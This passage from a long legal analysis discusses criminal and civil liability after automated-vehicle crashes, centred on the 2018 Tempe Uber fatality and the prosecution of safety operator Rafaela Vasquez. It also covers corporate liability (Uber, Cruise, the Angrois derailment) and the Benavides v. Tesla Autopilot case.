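Kratter and Morrison base their account on the phones' cases, which were black for the work phone and shiny gold for the personal phone. They say the in-car video shows Vasquez taking out the black phone at the start of the shift and putting it near her knee, where she kept looking. The only media application on that phone was YouTube. They say the video also shows her picking up the gold phone after the crash, from what appears to be the passenger seat, to make calls. By this account, she was only listening to the show through the car's Bluetooth, which Uber allowed.

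This is fairly good evidence of which phone was near her knee, because a jury could have compared the video with the phones, but it is much weaker evidence that she was reading Slack. The lawyers said the police's extraction software could not detect Slack messages, so their motion includes no phone record of any message she read. Slack keeps a history of timestamped messages, and Uber's copy might have shown whether there was enough to occupy her for nearly 11 minutes.

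The change in her account also weakens the defence. Vasquez told the NTSB in 2018 that she had been looking at the tablet, and she first told police that she had brought only her work phone. She may have been confused or frightened, but a prosecutor would have asked why she did not give the Slack explanation in that interview.

The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. This conclusion may not be independent support for the police, because Kratter and Morrison say that the agency relied on many of the police detective's findings about her distraction. If so, the NTSB could have repeated a police mistake about the two phones. Such a mistake would not affect the agency's measurements of her gaze, since they record where she looked rather than what was on the screen.

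Reading work messages would have been less blameworthy than watching television, because Vasquez could say that her employer had told her to read them. It would still have deserved some blame, because an operator who receives a message at 44 mph can usually wait until the car stops, and Herzberg was in the same danger whichever phone Vasquez was looking at.

### A reasonable driver or a reasonable supervisor

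Criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would do "in the situation", according to Arizona State Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*. Maricopa County's chief prosecutor at the time of the indictment presented the case as one of distracted driving, according to Voice Media Group's *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*. Kratter and Morrison argued that the grand jury should have compared Vasquez with a reasonable supervisor rather than a reasonable driver, because she was watching a car drive itself.

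The lawyers quote the detective as telling the jurors that he was concerned with "what we expect of most people" and had not looked into the available technology, since most people do not have it. They acknowledge in a footnote that he was talking about Volvo's technology, which makes the quotation less damaging than it sounds. But they also say that nobody mentioned automation complacency to the grand jury. That omission is more serious, because the jurors could not compare Vasquez with a reasonable supervisor without knowing how supervising affects a person's attention.

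The defence seems right about the standard, because the law refers to the situation and Vasquez's situation differed from a driver's in ways that affect attention. However, that standard might not have helped her. A safety operator gets far less feedback from the road than a driver does, which is a reason to expect less of her. But a jury could reasonably have expected more of her than of a commuter, because Uber paid her specifically to watch, she knew that the system was unfinished, and during a week of training in Pittsburgh instructors had programmed the car to make mistakes for her to catch.

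The views of other operators help show what a reasonable supervisor would do. Wired spoke to nine, some of whom put the blame squarely on Vasquez. One said that when he and his colleagues saw the video, most of them wondered what she had been looking at. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for photographing a contrail, rejected any comparison between his lapse and hers. Some had reason to resent her, because many of the nine took pride in preventing crashes and Uber laid off its remaining Tempe operators after this crash. But they knew the work and did not consider her conduct normal.

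### Whether a typical lapse can be a gross deviation

The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Kratter and Morrison concluded that her conduct could not "by definition" be a gross deviation, because a lapse cannot be both typical and grossly abnormal.

Evidence suggests that lapses on this scale are common. In the insurance institute's study of Volvo's driver assistance system, described earlier, the volunteers were distracted about 30% of the time. Vasquez looked down 34% of the time. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the volunteers were private drivers rather than paid operators, but the similarity makes it difficult to portray her as uniquely careless. According to the defence motion, a technical programme manager at Uber also told police that other operators had fallen asleep in the cars.

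In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that nobody could watch the same monotonous route attentively for 73 laps. He thinks the important question is why Vasquez felt comfortable looking away, and answers that dozens of uneventful laps had taught her that nothing would happen. He concludes that she should not have faced charges. Green wrongly treats her as a Level 3 user who could expect a timely request to take over, when Uber had trained her to intervene without one. This mistake does not affect his point about the laps.

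But the defence cannot show that conduct was reasonable merely by showing that it was typical. The law compares a defendant with a reasonable person, who may behave better than the average one. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit by 20 mph, that does not make their speed reasonable. Typical behaviour matters more when people cannot do otherwise. Drivers can refrain from speeding, but it would be unfair to convict someone for failing to stay alert for hours if no human being can do it.

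The phone matters so much because a supervisor who props one up to watch a show has made a choice, whereas attention can drift without anyone deciding to let it. A prosecutor can place the fault in that choice, even if the supervisor hardly notices each glance that follows. Courts reason similarly about drivers who lose consciousness. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had a seizure and killed four children, because he had chosen to drive while knowing that he was prone to seizures.

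The timing supports this argument. The show began at about the time Vasquez reached the test route, so the monotony of that evening's drive cannot explain why she started it. But months of earlier shifts could have made watching a show seem harmless. The distinction between choosing and drifting is also less sharp than it appears, because a choice to use a phone may itself result from complacency. Adam Caplinger chose to take a photograph in his test car but did not remember typing afterwards.

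If Vasquez was watching the show, a jury could probably have found a gross deviation. The case would have been much weaker if she was only listening to it, as Uber allowed, and glancing at messages she believed she had to read. The dispute over two phone cases was therefore important.

### Causation and the NTSB's "probable cause"

The detective told the grand jury that the crash "should have been easily avoided". Kratter and Morrison replied that he had used an unrealistically fast reaction time and exaggerated how long Vasquez was looking away. They also complained that nothing in the transcript shows prosecutors gave the jurors Arizona's statute on causation, under which the first test is whether the result would have occurred without the conduct.

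Some attentive people would have failed to stop in the time available in Tempe, but the causation test concerns Herzberg's death rather than the collision. Using the slower reaction time, the police calculated that the car would still have been moving at 12 mph when it reached the point of impact. The lawyers criticize the prosecution because the grand jury heard no evidence that a collision at that speed would be fatal, but this helps the prosecution on causation. If an attentive operator would have hit Herzberg at 12 mph and she would probably have survived, then the inattention was still a cause of her death.

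The defence also emphasised that Herzberg had crossed illegally, at night, with methamphetamine in her blood and no light on her bicycle. In Arizona, a victim's negligence is no defence to negligent homicide, according to the summary of *State v. Shumway* in vLex's *§ 6.4 HOMICIDE*. But a jury may consider the victim's conduct when deciding whether the defendant was criminally negligent. Herzberg's behaviour was therefore most relevant to how foreseeable the danger was. Vasquez's lawyers said that she had never met a jaywalker on her previous laps, although other operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely.

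The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" of the crash, and Newsday reported this as the "main cause". Neither phrase settles legal causation, because the NTSB does not assign fault. Green thinks the agency follows an old convention in transport safety, in which the probable cause is the event closest in time to the accident and earlier events are contributing factors. He adds that the NTSB applies the convention inconsistently, because Herzberg's crossing was just as close in time but is listed only as a contributing factor.

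A court does not have to choose one main cause. If Herzberg would have lived had Vasquez watched the road, and would also have lived had Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, then both failures pass the first test of causation. The NTSB found only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time to react. That finding could suffice in a civil court, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

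The NTSB's "probable cause" is also different from the probable cause that a grand jury looks for. The defence wanted the jurors to hear about the agency's report because most of its findings concerned Uber. But the NTSB also blamed Vasquez's use of her personal phone, so the full report might have helped the prosecution as much as the defence.

### Later prosecutions

Private drivers who use driver assistance find it harder to argue for a special standard, because the law still treats them as drivers. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing two people. Newsday reported that the prosecution of the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated system.

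At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel. The car's data showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation. As in Tempe, the case ended in a plea bargain, so no jury decided how far reliance on the system reduced his fault.

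In 2024, Pennsylvania authorities charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with offences that included homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. That charge depends mainly on intoxication and whether it caused the deaths, so prosecutors do not have to show how attentively a sober person would have supervised the car. This makes the case simpler to prosecute, but less useful as a guide to how courts would treat an ordinary lapse in attention.

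A crash near Seattle in April 2024 was closer to an ordinary lapse of attention. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit and killed a motorcyclist, and police arrested the driver on suspicion of vehicular homicide after he said he had been looking at his phone. An admission like this removes the dispute that complicated the Vasquez case, but leaves open whether using a phone while trusting the car to drive is less serious than using one while steering by hand.

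In 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow in similar cases, about a drunk man who had switched on his car's assistance system, used a device to defeat its monitoring and gone to sleep in the passenger seat. The court treated him as the driver and upheld his criminal responsibility for dangerous driving. On this reasoning, a driver assistance system cannot take over the legal role of driver, even when nobody is behind the wheel. The decision makes it hard for drivers to shift blame to a Level 2 system, but it gives little guidance on drivers whose attention merely faded, because this man had deliberately disabled a safeguard.

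### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez was the only person charged over Herzberg's death, although the NTSB had also criticised Uber and Arizona's regulators. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human in an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, which protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, whether or not anyone intends it.

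One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. She argues that discussion of the crash concentrated on their mistakes and gave too little attention to the automation that had shaped their skills and left them with a confusing emergency. Bainbridge had predicted that operators of automated systems would get little practice and then suddenly face difficult situations.

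Parts of the Tempe case fit the idea well. Uber had removed several safeguards, and its representatives told investigators within days that avoiding Herzberg had been Vasquez's job. Press coverage shifted from the company to Vasquez once police released the Hulu record. According to Wired, some of it dwelt on her old convictions and her being transgender, neither of which was relevant to how she supervised the car.

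The idea fits Vasquez's case less well in another respect, because Elish is concerned with people who had little control over the system. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and, if she had been looking, probably enough time to use it, though her job was not designed to keep her attentive. A robotaxi monitor in the passenger seat would fit the idea better, since that person could pay full attention and still be unable to reach the brake.

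A more general objection is that calling someone a crumple zone describes where blame falls but doesn't establish that the blame is undeserved. Any guilty operator of a complicated machine could claim to be one. Showing that the description is fair requires comparing the person's share of the blame with their actual ability to prevent the harm. Vasquez alone faced prison for the Tempe crash, which had several causes. This is the strongest evidence of a mismatch in her case, but it is weak support for the suggestion that she deserved no blame.

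### Experiments on blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people blame the human too readily. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, they asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver operated the car, and a second could step in and override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

Awad and colleagues found that when only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people put more blame on the one that made it. When the two shared control of the car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Tempe was such a case, because the software failed to brake and the human failed to correct it. Awad and colleagues warned that if juries set the standard for such cars case by case, they might react too weakly to faults in the automation, and suggested that national rules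 might be necessary instead.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. If jurors respond in the same way when applying the reasonable-supervisor standard, telling them about automation complacency may not be enough to change their verdict, although Vasquez's lawyers assumed that it would matter a great deal.

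Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2021) reports four experiments, with a total of 1,045 people, that compared crashes caused by a human with equivalent crashes caused by the automation in a partly automated car. Participants judged the automation's crashes more harshly and assigned more blame to the automation and its creators, partly because those crashes provoked stronger negative feelings.

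The results can be reconciled. Liu and Du compared crashes in which one party was at fault, whereas Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both were at fault. People may dislike a machine that kills someone but still blame the human more if that person was there to prevent the death. This would put supervisors at a disadvantage, because almost every crash that leads to charges against a supervisor involves failures by both the human and the machine.

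Participants in these studies read a short description and rate blame with no consequences for anyone, while jurors hear disputed evidence, follow a judge's instructions and have to agree on a verdict. Blaming someone is also different from finding a gross deviation beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers could come closer to a real trial by giving mock juries the video, phone evidence and grand jury testimony from a case like Tempe, letting half of the juries hear an expert on automation complacency, and comparing the verdicts.

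## Criminal responsibility of companies and managers

In a short letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk (2019), ruled out charging Vasquez's employer and gave no reasons. A grand jury indicted Vasquez seventeen months later.

### The decision not to charge Uber

The crash happened in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). To avoid a conflict of interest, they passed the case to Polk's office, which agreed only to decide on charges. Polk wrote that after a thorough review there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". That removed the conflict, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County. She also thought the collision video probably gave a false picture of events, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat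 should have seen.

Polk did not say which offences she had considered, or whether the law or the evidence was the obstacle to charging Uber. Her finding covered the corporation and left open whether any individual manager or engineer had committed a crime. When she made her decision, federal investigators had disclosed that the car's automatic braking was off (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*), but the NTSB did not publish its findings on Uber's safety culture until that November. Maricopa County could have reconsidered the case against Uber after those findings came out, because a decision not to charge is not an acquittal and Arizona has no time limit for prosecuting a homicide.

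The case against Vasquez therefore went to an office that had once partnered with Uber, even though her most obvious defence was to blame the company. Nothing suggests that the old campaign influenced the prosecutors, but a written explanation would have made the decision on Uber easier to trust.

Investigators also relied on Uber for much of their evidence. Wired reports that Uber employees helped police find the right footage, then downloaded and analysed the car's data because the software was proprietary. Uber paid for Vasquez's lawyer, and its own attorney sat in on her NTSB interview. The technical programme manager who phoned the lead detective warned him in a recorded 48-minute call not to count on Uber to be fully forthcoming. He called the company "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". His remarks were mostly opinion, but he could have told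 the detective which documents to ask for.

### How a company can commit a crime

A company can intend or overlook something only through people, so the law has to settle whose fault counts as the company's. There are three main approaches.

| Whose fault counts | Where the rule applies | What prosecutors would have needed against Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee, acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit | US federal law | An offence by Vasquez herself |
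| A senior manager | Arizona, for most felonies; Britain, for most offences | An offence that a particular senior manager committed or, in Arizona, recklessly tolerated |
| The organisation as a whole | Britain, for deaths | A gross failure in how Uber ran its tests |

The US Supreme Court adopted the first rule in 1909, in a case about a railway whose employees had paid illegal rebates. Later federal courts held a company liable even when the employee had disobeyed its instructions, so under this rule a ban on phones alone would not have protected Uber. But a death on a city street normally falls under state law, and Arizona's code is narrower. A company is guilty of most felonies there, including negligent homicide, only if its directors or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime.

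Vasquez's lapse alone could not have made Uber guilty under that rule. Prosecutors might have argued that senior managers recklessly tolerated operators who used their phones, but Uber had dismissed or retrained the ones it caught, which doesn't look like tolerance. A better theory would have been that a senior manager was criminally negligent in removing the second operator without adding another check on the one who remained.

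Charging Uber would have been unusual, but American prosecutors do sometimes charge companies over deaths. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. In 2020 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer, convicting a company in Britain long required proof that someone representing its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. This favoured large companies, because their directors are rarely close enough to a fatal mistake to be guilty of it themselves, whereas the owner of a small building firm may be standing beside an unsafe trench.

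Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, extends the change to all offences, so a company is now guilty if a senior manager commits a crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority. According to the law firm Withers, a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how a company runs a substantial part of its activities, or who actually manages them. Job titles don't matter, and good compliance procedures are no defence (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026).

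The change probably matters less for deaths than for other offences, because companies can already be prosecuted for a separate offence under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. It could matter a lot if a senior manager lied to investigators after a crash.

### The Tempe facts under the 2007 Act

The 2007 Act covers only fatal harm suffered in the United Kingdom, so applying it to the Tempe crash is hypothetical. The prosecution must prove that the way an organisation managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The way senior management managed or organised those activities must also be a substantial element in the breach.

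| Element | Best evidence against Uber | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | It tested vehicles commercially on a public road | Strong |
| Causation | Volvo's disabled braking would probably have prevented or softened the crash | Fairly strong |
| Gross breach | It cut back other safeguards and rarely checked the one that remained | Arguable |
| Senior management's role | The cut to one operator affected the whole test programme | Arguable |

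Defence lawyers would argue that Vasquez freely chose to play a television show, and that her choice broke the causal link between the company's failings and the death. But Uber needed safeguards precisely because operators might stop watching. If an operator's inattention excused the company's failure to guard against it, the duty to do so would mean very little.

A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of the organisation. Jurors must consider whether the organisation broke health and safety law, and may consider whether its "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged the failure. A poor safety culture is therefore evidence of how serious a breach was.

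Uber would argue in its defence that it trained operators for three weeks, banned phones, dismissed people who used them and had a technical reason for disabling Volvo's braking. A jury could reasonably decide either way. The cut to one operator looks like the prosecution's best point, since Google had abandoned its own trial in 2013 after employees stopped watching the road.

Proving senior management's role is difficult because Uber could best explain the decisions that senior managers most clearly made. The failure to review footage is harder to excuse, but site managers were largely responsible for it, and they may be too junior to count as senior management. A prosecutor would have to argue that their superiors were at fault for never making sure that the footage was reviewed. That argument has some merit because the head of operations also carried out a safety manager's duties.

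A convicted organisation faces an unlimited fine, and the court can order it to correct the failure and publicise the conviction. The Act doesn't provide for prison sentences, and prosecutors can't charge a manager with helping the company commit the offence. They can charge a manager separately with gross negligence manslaughter, but must prove that person's own guilt.

### Knowledge spread among many people

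Parliament passed the 2007 Act partly because of failed prosecutions like the one that followed the Zeebrugge disaster. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The bridge had no light to show the captain that they were open, and managers had dismissed earlier requests for one. A manslaughter case against the operating company collapsed in 1990, because the prosecution could not show that any one senior person was guilty and the judge would not add several people's failings together.

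Knowledge at Uber was similarly scattered. Engineers knew that the software made no allowance for pedestrians away from crosswalks and suppressed braking in an emergency. Trainers were uneasy about operators working alone. Managers in Tempe knew that they seldom reviewed the footage, and executives had Robbie Miller's warning about damaged cars and poorly trained operators. Anyone who knew all of this would have had good reason to expect a serious crash, but there is no evidence that any one person knew it all.

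American federal courts have sometimes allowed prosecutors to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court held that a bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, so one employee's knowledge of a reporting rule could be added to another's knowledge of a customer's withdrawals. Later courts have been more sceptical. Combining knowledge works best when a crime depends on knowing certain facts. Recklessness also requires someone to recognise a danger and disregard it, and employees who each see only part of the danger have not done that.

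A company could then avoid guilt by keeping its staff badly informed. The 2007 Act deals with this by directing the inquiry at the organisation itself. If nobody at Uber had the job of combining the engineers' knowledge with the site managers', that gap could be part of the breach.

### Cruise's false report

Cruise was much easier to prosecute because many of its employees knew the same important fact. In the October 2023 crash described earlier, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light, then fled, according to Local News Matters (2024). The driverless Cruise car then ran her over and stopped, but it did not detect her underneath and dragged her while trying to pull over.

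The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out what Cruise then told NHTSA:

1. On a video call the next morning, employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play.
2. That afternoon, Cruise filed a report that had to describe events before, during and after the crash. It left out the dragging.
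3. The same day, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video but did not correct the report.
4. Ten days after the crash, Cruise filed another report, again without correcting the omission.

Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 the company entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put the charge on hold but could revive it if Cruise broke the terms. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay $500,000, cooperate with investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

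The crime was filing a false report, not injuring the woman. A charge over her injuries would have been much harder to prove, because a human driver caused the first collision and prosecutors would have had to identify someone whose recklessness explained why the car did not detect a person beneath it. The false report involved one document and one omission, and prosecutors did not have to piece together what the company knew.

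Cruise's intent was less clear. Its own lawyers had found no proof that it meant to mislead, and handing over the full video on the same day is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide it. Cruise's later admission doesn't settle the question, much as Vasquez's guilty plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking. Half a million dollars is the usual federal maximum for a company convicted of a felony, but it was a small sum for General Motors to pay to avoid a trial of its subsidiary.

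### A driver and a safety manager on trial in Spain

Prosecutors in Tempe never took a manager to court. A Spanish court tried one after a high-speed train derailed at Angrois, near Santiago de Compostela, on 24 July 2013, killing 80 people. The driver, Francisco Garzón, had entered a curve with a limit of 80 km/h at 200 km/h while on the phone to the train's guard. The guard had called about which track to use at a later station, according to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment*.

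As in Tempe, a company had switched off an automatic safeguard. The train carried ERTMS, a European control system that brakes a speeding train, but the system had caused delays and the rail operator Renfe wanted to go back to an older one. Andrés Cortabitarte, safety director of the track company Adif, authorised the change in 2012 without a risk assessment. Contractors had already identified the curve as a possible derailment risk, and no equipment there checked a train's speed automatically, so slowing down was left entirely to Garzón.

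In 2024 a judge sentenced both men to two and a half years in prison. She gave two causes for the crash, the driver's distraction and the lack of a safety system, according to NDTV's *Train Driver Convicted Over Spain's Worst Crash In Decades That Killed 79*. In January 2026 an appeal court upheld Garzón's conviction and acquitted Cortabitarte by two votes to one. Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, gives the majority's reasons:

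- No Spanish or European rule at the time clearly required the extra risk assessment.
- The prosecution had not proved to near-certainty that an assessment would have led Adif to restore the system and so prevented the crash.
- Judges had to assess Cortabitarte's decisions by what people knew when he made them, without hindsight.

The dissenting judge thought that European standards did require an assessment, and that skipping it had put the whole burden on the driver. She also noted that Cortabitarte had signed the line's safety certificate without checking that it met the requirements.

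Garzón remains the only person convicted, and although the judgment is final, he has not gone to prison. The drivers' union asked the government to pardon him, and in September 2026 the trial judge supported a full pardon of his prison sentence, while the local chief prosecutor favoured a partial one. esRadio's *La juez del accidente del Alvia informa a favor del indulto* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that his lapse was grave but very brief, and that poor signalling and missing speed controls had made its consequences worse. El Español's *La jueza suspende la entrada a prisión del maquinista de Angrois* (2026) reports that on 15 October she suspended his entry into prison until the government decides.

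Garzón's conviction suggests that Vasquez's account of reading work messages might have failed as a defence, because his distraction was also part of his job. Cortabitarte's acquittal suggests that a manager prosecuted over the Tempe crash would also have had a good chance of acquittal. In 2018 Arizona had few rules for a manager to break, and Uber's choices look worse in hindsight.

The case against Uber would have been stronger on causation, however. A risk assessment prevents a crash only if somebody acts on its results, so the Spanish court had to guess what Adif would have done with one. Uber removed working equipment, and Volvo's simulations estimate fairly directly what that equipment would have achieved.

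### Whether to prosecute companies and engineers

One argument for prosecuting companies is that the threat of punishment is more likely to influence managers than operators. An operator who doesn't notice her own glances away from the road can't easily be deterred from making them. Managers decide on crew sizes and braking rules in meetings, with time to weigh the consequences, so a credible threat could change their decisions. Prosecuting companies would also put more of the blame on the people with the most control over the system, who Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests receive too little of it.

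Fines may be too small to deter companies. If Uber's 254 operators in Tempe had all worked alone for 2,000 hours a year at $24 an hour, giving each a partner would have cost about $12 million a year in wages. A fine the size of Cruise's would equal about two weeks of those wages, and a company would give it even less weight because prosecution is unlikely. Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales suggest fines of £3 million to £20 million for a large company convicted of corporate manslaughter, which is closer to the amount saved by not hiring partners. Losing permission to operate may deter companies more than a fine of either size.

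Critics worry that prosecutions discourage people from reporting problems. Miller's email would have been a valuable exhibit in a trial of Uber. A company that feared such a trial might tell managers to raise concerns by phone, or send every safety review through its lawyers. Engineers might stop recording near misses, and investigators would lose evidence they need to prevent further crashes. This is a serious objection, especially to prosecutions for honest design mistakes.

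The worry applies much less to cases like Cruise's, where the crime was a failure to report. Prosecutors rewarded Cruise's openness after the event, giving it credit in the agreement for publishing its internal investigation, sharing privileged documents and making witnesses available. Britain's new rule encourages openness less. Hargreaves (2026) observes in *Section 250* that a company is exposed to prosecution however good its compliance framework is, although prosecutors can take the framework into account when deciding whether to charge.

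Prosecuting people higher up could also produce a more senior scapegoat. The engineer who programmed the one-second braking delay was responding to a real problem with false alarms, and probably did not decide how many people rode in the car. Charging that engineer would repeat the mistake of singling out one person's contribution to a crash that had several causes. Cortabitarte's signature on the safety certificate made him easier to identify than the people at Renfe who had wanted the system off.

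One remedy is to name the responsible person in advance and give them real power. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the infestation and did not. That doctrine mainly concerns food and drugs and usually leads to minor penalties. If it applied to vehicle testing, senior managers would find it harder to plead ignorance of the video checks, but a company could still name someone with no power to stop the tests.

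Clear duties would make these prosecutions fairer, because managers would know beforehand what the law required. France has begun to do this by making manufacturers criminally responsible for some offences committed while a car drives itself, and Britain has created offences for companies that withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. After Angrois, the manager was acquitted partly because there was no such duty, and the victims' association regretted that after 13 years nobody was responsible, according to *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada* (Pérez Vilar, 2026).

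## Civil liability and compensation

An injured person can recover money from a company that no prosecutor would charge, because civil courts require a lower standard of proof. Suppose a test vehicle in Arizona hits a pedestrian while its safety operator is looking at a phone. The pedestrian survives, and a jury values her injuries at $3 million. She has up to four claims.

| Claim | What she must prove | Main difficulty |
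|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the operator | The operator did not take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | The operator cannot pay |
| The employer's vicarious liability | The operator was negligent while doing the job | The company may say that the operator was not doing the job |
| The employer's own negligence | Careless training, staffing or oversight contributed to the injury | The evidence is in the company's files |
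| Product liability | A defect in the design or warnings caused the injury | She needs expert witnesses, and nobody has sold the prototype |

The claim against the operator is the easiest to prove, but it would recover very little money. At $24 an hour, an operator earns about $48,000 a year, so $3 million is more than 60 years' pay. The pedestrian would therefore pursue the employer through vicarious liability. The company might argue that looking at a phone was not part of the operator's job, but courts usually treat doing a job badly as still doing the job, even when the employee breaks a rule. An employer can sometimes reclaim the money from the employee, but this is rarely worth the trouble, so operators are more likely to go to prison than to pay compensation.

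A claim over the company's own negligence can be useful even when vicarious liability already makes the company pay. It can succeed if the jury excuses the operator, and it can support punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. It also makes the conduct of the company's management an issue at trial. In some US states, a company can block the claim by admitting that it must pay for the operator's negligence. The pedestrian's compensation stays the same, but the jury may never hear that managers did not check the video.

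The pedestrian's own fault also reduces her compensation. If the jury sets damages at $3 million and assigns 20% of the fault to her for crossing outside a crosswalk, 30% to the operator and 50% to the company, the company pays $2.4 million, because it is liable for its employee's share as well as its own.

She would be much worse off if the car belonged to a commuter using driver assistance. Suppose her damages are $3 million and the jury puts 50% of the fault on the commuter and 30% on the carmaker. Arizona generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the carmaker owes $900,000 and the commuter owes $1.5 million. But the state requires drivers to carry only $25,000 of injury insurance per person. Unless the commuter has better insurance or savings, she gets $925,000, an amount that depends mostly on the carmaker's share of the fault.

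### Inattention that the maker could foresee

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

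Both tests depend on what the maker could foresee, so a lapse typical of automation complacency is good evidence for a claimant suing a carmaker. If the maker could predict that drivers would stop watching, it should have allowed for that in the design, perhaps with better monitoring or by limiting where the system works. In the criminal case against Rafaela Vasquez, her lawyers also argued that her lapse was typical, but this was at best a partial defence.

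Carmakers reply that the driver accepted the duty to watch. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that almost any safety feature will embolden a few reckless users, and that the law has never required a foolproof product. It adds that carmakers could reduce their liability by leaving out driver assistance, but that more people would then die.

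The driver's acceptance of the duty is strong evidence that the driver was at fault, but it does not clear the maker, whose design may also have been a cause. The point about leaving features out is weaker than it looks, because a car without driver assistance gives its driver no reason to think it will steer or brake by itself. The claim against the maker is that the feature changed how people drive, and that the maker knew it.

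### The Key Largo crash

A Florida jury considered these arguments in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. According to Marquette Law School, he was on the phone to American Airlines to book a flight. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured.

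McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. At 62 mph a car takes 11 seconds to cover that distance, so he had far more time than the Tempe operator. The car's software detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alert. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 150 feet away, and showed only a visual message, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor.

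The victims' side alleged three main defects:

| Alleged defect | Evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | The manual limited its steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on a two-lane rural road. Cadillac already restricted where its own system worked | Industry guidance left the driver to decide when to use a Level 2 system |
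| Monitoring was too weak | Autopilot had shut McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. He often got it back by putting the car briefly in Park | A maker need not design a car that tolerates every error |
| The car did not brake or warn | It had detected the hazards | The braking system was for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and no car in 2019 would have stopped |

The monitoring claim looks the strongest, because Tesla's own records showed McGee's habits. On the last trip, Autopilot had already shut off once and was one warning chime away from shutting off again. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, thought the suspensions Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would "probably" have kept him off Autopilot that day. The argument that no car could have stopped does not rebut this claim, which concerns whether he should have had Autopilot at all.

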